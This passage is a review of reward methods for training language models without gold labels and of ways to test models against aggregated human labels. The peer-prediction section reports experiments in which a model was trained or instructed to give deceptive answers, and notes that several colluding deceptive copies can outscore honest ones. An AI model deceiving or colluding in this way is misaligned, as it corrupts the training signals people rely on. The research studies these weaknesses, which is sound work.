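Direct tests of majority-vote rewards on misconceptions or opinions are hard to find. The nearest encouraging result is from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), in which training without gold labels matched training with them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But that method looks for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another, rather than rewarding majority answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines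 a related danger, using data in which a feature other than truth stands out more to the model. A model that followed such a feature would make the same kind of mistake across questions, so its wrong labels would not cancel out.

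## Changing the reward so that a correct minority answer can survive

Majority-vote training can eliminate right answers that a model would otherwise sometimes give. *TRUER* measured this with Llama-3.1-8B on 370 MATH-500 questions. After majority-vote training, the right answer appeared at least once in 32 samples on 67% of the questions, compared with 92% after training on gold rewards. Researchers have proposed several rewards that give minority answers a better chance, and these differ mainly in what information they add to the vote.

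In an example from *TRUER*, 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 give the right one and four give other wrong answers. Suppose those four answers all differ from one another. With a majority-vote reward, GRPO gives the same scores as in the earlier 9-to-7 vote, +0.88 for each of the 18 wrong samples that agree and −1.13 for each of the 10 correct ones.

### Declining to reward a weak vote

GRPO reinforces the leading answer most strongly when it wins with few votes. If a share *f* of the samples matches the leading answer, each of those samples scores √((1 − *f*)/*f*). With 32 samples, the score is 0.88 when 18 match, and 2.65 when the vote is scattered and only 4 match.

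Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, reward the most common answer only if it appears in at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise an answer if it appears in fewer than 12.5% of the samples and the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. They reason that wrong answers are easier to recognise than right ones when the vote is scattered.

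With 32 samples per vote, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's average over five tests from 33.1% with majority-vote rewards to 34.7%. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 2.6% to 8.4%, but its score on Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, fell from 31.6% to 29.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 41.6% to 49.3%. Most of that gain came from Minerva, where majority-vote training peaked at 14.5% and then got worse, while the new method reached 41.6%. The average gain on the other four tests was 2.8 points.

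The rule does not help in the example. The wrong answer has 56% of the samples and leads by 25 points, so it still earns the reward. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the worst damage came from plausible wrong majorities, which could easily pass such a threshold too.

Majority answers can become less accurate as agreement rises. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) compares training methods on unfamiliar problems. With one method, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose above 60%, so a higher agreement threshold would have selected worse labels. With the paper's own method, accuracy rose from 60% to 89%.

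### Rewarding the whole spread of answers

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) describes DARE, a method that rewards each answer roughly in proportion to its share of the samples. If the model is equally certain of every answer in the example, the most common wrong answer gets 0.56, the right one 0.31 and each of the others 0.03. After GRPO's rescaling, the right answer scores −0.57 instead of −1.13, so training still makes it less likely, but more slowly.

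DARE also divides each answer's count by the model's average uncertainty while writing it. If the samples with the right answer were half as uncertain as the rest, the right answer would get 0.48 and the common wrong one 0.43. A bonus favours uncommon answers that the model is certain of, and a cut-off removes very rare answers.

DARE gives a correct minority answer less protection on yes-or-no questions. When a reward takes only two values, GRPO rescales them to the same two scores whatever the values are. If the model is equally certain of "yes" and "no", DARE therefore produces the same update as a majority vote.

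DARE raised the average score on five tests by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 2.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with majority-vote rewards. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 15.8% to 19.8%, or about one more question out of 30. Du and colleagues assume that more common answers are more likely to be right, which is false for the questions that most need a remedy, those the majority gets wrong.

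### Using the model's confidence and reasoning

*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) also compares the reasoning behind the answers. It links samples that give the same answer. A link is stronger if the two texts use similar wording and if the model gave high probabilities to the words it wrote. All samples start with equal weight. In each round, a sample gains weight if it has strong links to other samples with high weight, and loses weight otherwise. The group that ends up with the most weight supplies the label.

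If all links are equally strong, the largest group wins, as in a majority vote. A right group of *n* samples can beat a larger wrong group of *m* samples if

$$\frac{c_{\text{right}}}{c_{\text{wrong}}} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{w_{\text{wrong}}}{w_{\text{right}}},$$

where *c* measures how similar the reasoning is within a group and *w* measures the model's confidence in it. In the example, (18 − 1)/(10 − 1) is 1.9, so with equal confidence the right group's reasoning would have to be 1.9 times as similar. If its confidence weight were twice as high, the threshold would fall to 0.94, and the right group would win with equally similar reasoning. With 8 right samples against 24 wrong ones, the threshold starts at 3.3. Mehrish and Vascon calculate that the confidence gap they observed would bring it below 1.

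The same formula can also favor a confident minority's wrong answer over the majority's correct one. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that confidence is a misleading signal when a model is systematically overconfident in its wrong answers.

The evaluation covered 42 combinations of models and tests, with three training runs each. On average, CoRE scored 21.7 points higher than the untrained models, and majority vote scored 20.4 points higher. Without either the confidence or the comparison of reasoning, CoRE's gain fell to about that of majority vote. Individual results varied more. On GPQA, CoRE beat majority vote by 7.5 points with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lost by 4.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the larger model, simply weighting votes by confidence scored 36.2%, compared with 28.7% for CoRE.

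### Running code to check answers

Majority-vote rewards become less accurate as questions get harder. In the *TRUER* experiments, 75.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's rewards were correct on MATH-500 and 61.5% on the harder AMC. For Qwen3-1.7B, 74.8% were correct on AMC and 61.4% on the even harder AIME 2024.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a second model to write a short program that solves the problem again. A sample whose answer matches the program's result counts as several votes, typically five. In one experiment, this check was correct for 73% of the samples. If it were equally accurate on right and wrong answers in the example, the right answer would get about 39 votes on average and the common wrong answer about 37. With only two competing answers, the right one would need at least 35% of the samples to win. Ignoring unconfirmed samples worked less well, because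 the check also rejects some right answers.

The method beat majority vote in all 15 comparisons, which covered five models and three mathematics tests. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with majority-vote rewards, 18.3% when the second model judged samples without running code, and 20.8% when it ran code. The check changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions but only 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions. Majorities are wrong much more often on AIME, so the check probably left most of the wrong majority answers there in place.

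The largest benefit was on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking answers with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

A checker adds no information if it just copies the answer it is checking. When the researchers used a checker with only 0.5 billion parameters, it often wrote a program that printed the sample's own answer. With this checker, a model of the same size averaged 14.3%, below the 15.7% it reached with majority vote.

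### Training a checker on other questions

*TRUER* trains a checker on one set of questions with gold labels, then uses it on a different set. The training emphasises majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right. The checker examines the most common answer and, if it rejects that, the second most common. If it rejects both, the question yields no reward. In the example, if the checker rejected the common wrong answer and accepted the right one, the reward would go to the 10 samples with the right answer instead of the 18 with the wrong one.

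In one comparison, an untrained checker accepted 52% of wrong answers and a trained one accepted 18%. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, using 130 labelled questions raised the share of correct rewards from 75.7% to 96.1%. After training, the right answer appeared at least once in 32 samples on 86% of the questions, compared with 67% under majority vote. Single-answer accuracy was higher than under majority vote in all nine configurations, though Qwen3-1.7B gained only 1.0 to 4.6 points. The checker could still accept a misconception that never comes up in the labelled questions.

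### Requiring a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to choose which answer to check. Software then tries to prove that answer correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, samples with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.

If the attempt fails, the leading answer gets a penalty, and each remaining answer gets a reward based on how popular it is among the remaining answers. With a penalty strength of 1, the common wrong answer in the example gets −0.25, the right answer 0.43 and each of the others 0.04. The right answer can then become more common, win a later vote and go to the prover.

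A failed proof attempt does not show that an answer is wrong, because the software may have mistranslated the question or missed a proof that exists. If the majority is right in such a case, the fallback penalises it and gives the highest reward to the most popular wrong answer. A successful proof is much stronger evidence, provided that the Lean statement means the same as the original question.

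Chen and colleagues report that, across three models, their reward gave better results on mathematics than majority vote and other rewards that need no gold labels. Single-answer accuracy was comparable to that from training on gold answers, and the models' answers were more varied.

### Peer prediction between models

Peer prediction, which economists designed for paying people, can also supply a training reward. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a separate model, the "expert", predict what other models answered:

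$$S_s=\sum_t\big[\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)\big].$$

*A*ₛ is the answer they are scoring, *A*ₜ is another model's answer, and *P* is the probability the expert gives *A*ₜ. In their example, three models explain when a rule of legal evidence does not apply, and one of them makes up a story about a mind-reading specialist. The expert gives another model's answer a log-probability of −309.0 without the story and −325.4 with it, so the story scores −16.4 for that pair.

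Under this rule, an answer can earn points without matching the others. An expert who understands a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, so knowing the correct minority answer may help the expert predict the common mistake.

To test the reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to between 34.2% and 43.1%, depending on the length of training. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which recovered about half to three fifths of the lost accuracy. Although the expert used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters, this training worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The experiment did not include a majority-vote reward.

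A larger expert can make peer-prediction scores worse. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with a method based on consistency between answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 for peer prediction and 0.08 for consistency. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, it was −0.16 for peer prediction and 0.15 for consistency. Their explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone, so it depends more on what the other models said.

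The method also depends on how many of the other models are honest. Qiu and colleagues ran four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and instructed some to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest copies usually still scored higher, although the results were mixed when three copies were deceptive.

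The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all the models and experts have the same expectations about how answers correlate. A second proof lets their expectations differ, as long as the group is large and varied and the expectations are drawn from the same population. Both proofs cover only one model deceiving alone, not several colluding.

Like the payment rules for people, the method can reward an honest mistake that most of the models share. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80 across subject areas), but not in the humanities (0.02), and the correlation was negative in general knowledge (−0.56).

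### When most samples share a mistake

According to Wang and colleagues, a training program generally cannot detect when a model's most probable answer is wrong without outside supervision, because a wrong answer looks reliable when it is far more probable than the alternatives. They designed their cautious training method to limit only the harm from unlucky samples, and it matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons.

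| Remedy | Information it adds to the vote | Can it detect a confident mistake that most samples share? |
|---|---|---|
| Declining weak votes | The model's uncertainty, used only for penalties | No |
| DARE | The model's uncertainty | No, though it penalises the right answer less |
| CoRE | The model's confidence and the similarity of its reasoning | Only if the right samples are more confident or more alike |
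| Running code | The result of a program | Yes, if the program does not repeat the mistake |
| Trained checker | Gold labels for other questions | Yes, if it has learned to recognise that kind of mistake |
| Requiring a proof | A formal proof | It can withhold the reward, but cannot tell a wrong answer from a failed proof attempt |
| Peer prediction | Other models' answers and an expert's predictions | Not reliably, and probably not if the other models share the mistake |

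Outside checks are hardest to find for contested judgments. No program or proof can settle whether the Fox News tweet is offensive. A checker trained on that project's gold labels would learn little about such tweets, because those labels cover only clear cases.

Withholding the reward when a vote is close can keep training from settling some disagreements. But under the thresholds that Yan and colleagues chose, the majority answer to a yes-or-no question still earns a reward if it appears in more than 56.25% of the samples, so an answer that appears in 40% of them would get no protection.

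## Testing for majority bias without a full set of gold labels

A system that has learned to agree with aggregate labels will score well on any test that uses those labels as the answer key. Such a test shows that training worked, but not that the labels were right. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, a classifier trained on majority labels had an F1 of 57.32 against majority labels, while a set of models, one for each annotator, had 53.54. The first is better at predicting the majority label, but these scores don't show whether it is the better classifier.

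Disagreement between annotators reveals more about their accuracy than agreement does. If two annotators give different answers to 32% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot be above 84%. If they never disagree, their accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy and a lower limit on a model's, but any lower limit requires assumptions about how errors are related.

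### The agreement ratio

The agreement ratio from the Learn2Agree experiments divides the model's agreement with the annotators by the annotators' agreement with each other. A model can score above 1 just by following the majority, even though a score above 1 is supposed to mean that the model is better than the average annotator.

Suppose five annotators split four to one. A model that gives the majority's answer agrees with 80% of them, while only six of the ten pairs of annotators agree with each other. Using raw agreement, the ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. On a three-to-two split it is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a model that follows the majority scores highest when the annotators are most divided. If the lone dissenter in the four-to-one split is right, a model that gives the correct answer scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

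This may explain why, on the chronic-pain data, a model trained only on majority labels scored slightly higher than the best of the four experts. Wang and colleagues also pass each kappa through a function that turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, which narrows the gaps between scores. If the simulated X-ray annotators disagreed with the radiologist independently of one another, a model with a kappa of 0 would still score about 0.76. The trained models' scores of 0.76 to 0.78 on the X-rays therefore suggest agreement barely above chance.

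Low agreement among annotators also makes it easier for a model to do well on the ratio. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labelling scientific questions in astronomy had a kappa of only 0.17 with one another. Every model had a higher kappa than that with the expert, but none agreed closely enough to count as reliable. Two of the models had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, partly because both used only two of the available labels.

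A more careful comparison has the same weakness. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or that person better matches the others. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. A model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators, with an allowance for its lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. But a model that always gives the majority's answer can never lose a comparison, because it ties with anyone who voted with the majority and beats anyone who did not. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test that takes minority opinions into account.

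In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared 54 language models with three human experts in judging how well answers matched reference answers across 1,994 items. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Four models agreed with the experts unusually closely, with kappas of 0.804 to 0.813. Han and colleagues say this could mean greater reliability or oversimplified judgments.

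### Results for each group and each annotator

Overall agreement can be high even when the model often disagrees with one group of annotators. Suppose one group supplies 15% of the labels, and the model matches 60% of that group's labels and 95% of everyone else's. Overall agreement is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 95%, or about 90%.

The group's 60% needs to be compared with how often its own members agree. If they split 70 to 30 on every item, two members agree only 58% of the time, and the group's own majority answer matches just 70% of its labels. The model's shortfall is then 10 points rather than 35. The sample may also be too small to give a precise estimate. With 150 labels from the group, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 52% to 68%.

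Prolific annotators can dominate a score in the same way. In the Nigerian Pidgin data described earlier, one annotator labelled about twelve times as many posts as another. A model that matched 90% of the first annotator's labels and 50% of the second's would score 87% on their pooled labels, but only 70% if the two annotators' scores were averaged. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) therefore reports an average over annotators next to the pooled score. *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) also uses the range of individual scores to see which annotators a model represents poorly.

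### Removing annotators' own inconsistency

Scoring a model against individual labels penalises it for annotators' slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, try to remove these slips and keep the lasting disagreements. They compare the model's predictions with each person's *primary label*, the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times.

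The method starts with how often people contradict themselves when they see an item again. If that rate is *r*, the chance that any one label differs from the person's primary label is

$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

For toxic comments on which about 60% of annotators agreed, *r* was 0.291, so *f* is 0.176. With two possible labels, the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

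$$p^* = \frac{\max(p-f,\,0)}{1-2f},$$

where *p* is the share of "toxic" labels. If six of ten annotators chose "toxic", this gives 0.424/0.648, or 65%. A model that calls the comment toxic gets credit from 65% of people instead of full marks.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label, which is the best any classifier could do. It would get a perfect score on every task in an ordinary test.

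| Task and measure | Ordinary test | Individual labels as given | After removing inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, AUC | 1.00 | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles, accuracy | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content, accuracy | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs, accuracy | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words, accuracy | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A real toxicity classifier's AUC dropped from 0.973 to 0.726. It found 82.7% of the comments that the majority called toxic, but only 49.9% of the primary "toxic" labels. Only the toxicity and adult-content datasets included repeated labels. For the other datasets, the researchers estimated inconsistency less directly, from how well a statistical model could predict each person's labels.

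The method was tested on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy based on each person's most frequent label.

The correction always moves the estimate towards the more common label. If one annotator in ten dissents and *f* is 0.1, the estimated share of dissenters is 0. This is right if the dissent was careless. But *f* is an average over comments with similar votes, so the correction also discards the vote of a lone annotator who recognised a coded insult and would recognise it every time. The adjusted score measures how many people would accept a decision, not whether it is correct.

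### Spending a small gold budget

A project that can afford only a few gold labels learns most about the majority's mistakes by checking contested items. The experts should answer without seeing the votes. Suppose they check 100 contested items, chosen at random from all the contested ones, and find the majority right on 62. The 95% interval is

$$0.62 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times 0.38}{100}},$$

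or about 52% to 72%. The majority is probably better than a coin toss on such items, but not by much.

The 38 items with a wrong majority also directly test the trained model. If it repeats the majority's mistake on 35 of them, it has mostly learned to copy the majority, but if it corrects 20, it has learned something not reflected in the majority vote.

The 62% figure covers only contested items. If these make up 20% of the dataset, the majority's overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 12% to 92%, depending on the uncontested items. Suppose the experts also check 100 randomly chosen uncontested items and find the majority right on 97. Weighting each result by its share of the dataset gives an overall accuracy of 0.2 × 62% + 0.8 × 97% = 90%, with an interval of about 87% to 93%. Only the second sample can reveal mistakes that all the annotators share. With a 3% error rate among uncontested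 items, a dataset of 10,000 items would contain about 240 wrong labels that no annotator had disputed.

Language models can help find contested items when each item has only one or two human labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, gave texts from 14 political science studies to 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. The models disagreed most on texts that also divided the students, so the researchers suggest sending those texts to people for review. This method would miss a misconception that all the models share.

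*Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) uses a few gold checks to rate some workers, then rates others who never saw a gold item by how often they agree with the checked workers. For example, if a worker known to be 90% accurate agrees with a second worker on 74% of yes-or-no questions, the second worker's accuracy *p* satisfies 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.74, so *p* is 80%. As with the earlier estimates from agreement rates, shared errors would make this rating too high.

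### Comparing answers before and after training

Detecting entrenchment requires comparing the growth in the majority's share with the growth in accuracy. Suppose a model's most frequent answer makes up 64% of its samples before training and 93% afterwards, while a check against randomly selected gold labels finds that answer right on 62% of questions before and 65% after. The evidence supports a small improvement in accuracy, but the model's samples now nearly always agree. Users may still benefit, because a single sampled answer is now more likely to be the majority's. But they can no longer recognise a doubtful answer by disagreement among the samples.

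A comparison run helps separate the effect of the reward from other changes. With people, a project can pay a randomly chosen half for agreement and the other half a fixed amount, and give both halves the same information. With a model, it can train a second copy on gold rewards for a subset of questions. In Wilson and colleagues' comparison of this kind, the majority's share exceeded accuracy by a growing margin only with majority-vote rewards.

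A project can test for known misconceptions by planting items that the majority is known to get wrong, such as the question about Pennsylvania's capital or comments containing a slang phrase that most annotators misread. This adapts the common practice, described by Goel and Faltings, of mixing gold tasks into each worker's batch. They warn that workers can identify tasks that a project reuses too often. The project should keep the planted items out of training and measure how often the model gives the common wrong answer before and after training.

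The test also needs similar items on which the majority is right. Otherwise, a model that always contradicts the majority would get a perfect score. Planted items cannot detect misconceptions that nobody on the project knows about.

### Changing the rule or the annotators

A project that has kept the individual labels can rerun the analysis with a different aggregation rule with almost no extra work. Jha did this with the chatbot comparisons described earlier. Each pool supplied only two labels per comparison, so the rule for resolving a split mattered a great deal.

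| Rule for split votes between replies A and B | Experts and crowd chose opposite winners | Chatbots whose rank differed |
|---|---|---|
| Record a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |

The ranking stayed the same under three of these rules, but the rate of opposite winners varied twelvefold. Jha attributes the one changed ranking to the data's lean towards reply B, not to a difference between experts and crowdworkers. A project that had used only the rule that changed the ranking could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

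Changing the annotator pool can also change how well a model appears to agree with people. Jha tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the replies had a larger effect, reversing the judges' choices on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

A conclusion that holds under every rule is safer than one that doesn't, but it can still be wrong, because all the rules use the same votes.

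### When there is no right answer

For a question such as whether the Fox News tweet is offensive, a project can test whether a model represents people's views, but not whether it is accurate. The project first has to decide whose views count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) makes this an explicit choice. According to Stanford HAI, content moderators who used its system chose more diverse juries than the full set of annotators would have provided.

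The project also has to decide whether annotators may select more than one answer. As with the 60/40 vote described earlier, a forced choice does not show whether people are undecided or firmly split. Letting annotators select every answer they find reasonable would distinguish these cases. If a forced choice on a comment split 50/50, all annotators would select "toxic" if everyone found both answers reasonable, but only 50% would if half the people firmly held each view.

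A cut-off is necessary too. If 40% of people consider a comment toxic, a website with a 30% cut-off would remove it, and one with a 50% cut-off would not. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat the cut-off as a policy decision. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

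Once the project has made these choices, it can compare the model's predicted share of each view with the share in a fresh sample of people. This takes more people per item than a majority vote does. If 20% of the population holds a view, 33% of five-person panels will include nobody who holds it, compared with 1% of twenty-person panels. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that about 1,000 labels in total can give reproducible results if the project balances the number of items and the number of people per item to suit its measure.

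### Warning signs and next checks

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's share rises much faster than gold accuracy | The reward is strengthening existing answers | Compare with a run that does not reward agreement |
| The agreement ratio is above 1 | The model is accurate, or it follows the majority | Test it on items with a known wrong majority |
| One group's agreement is far below the average | The model has learned other people's view, or the group itself is divided | Measure agreement within the group and have its members label items again |
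| Annotators are unanimous on items that experts find difficult | A shared mistake | Check a random sample of unanimous items |
| Conclusions change with the aggregation rule | Many close votes, or groups with different views | Compare annotators pair by pair and report results under each rule |
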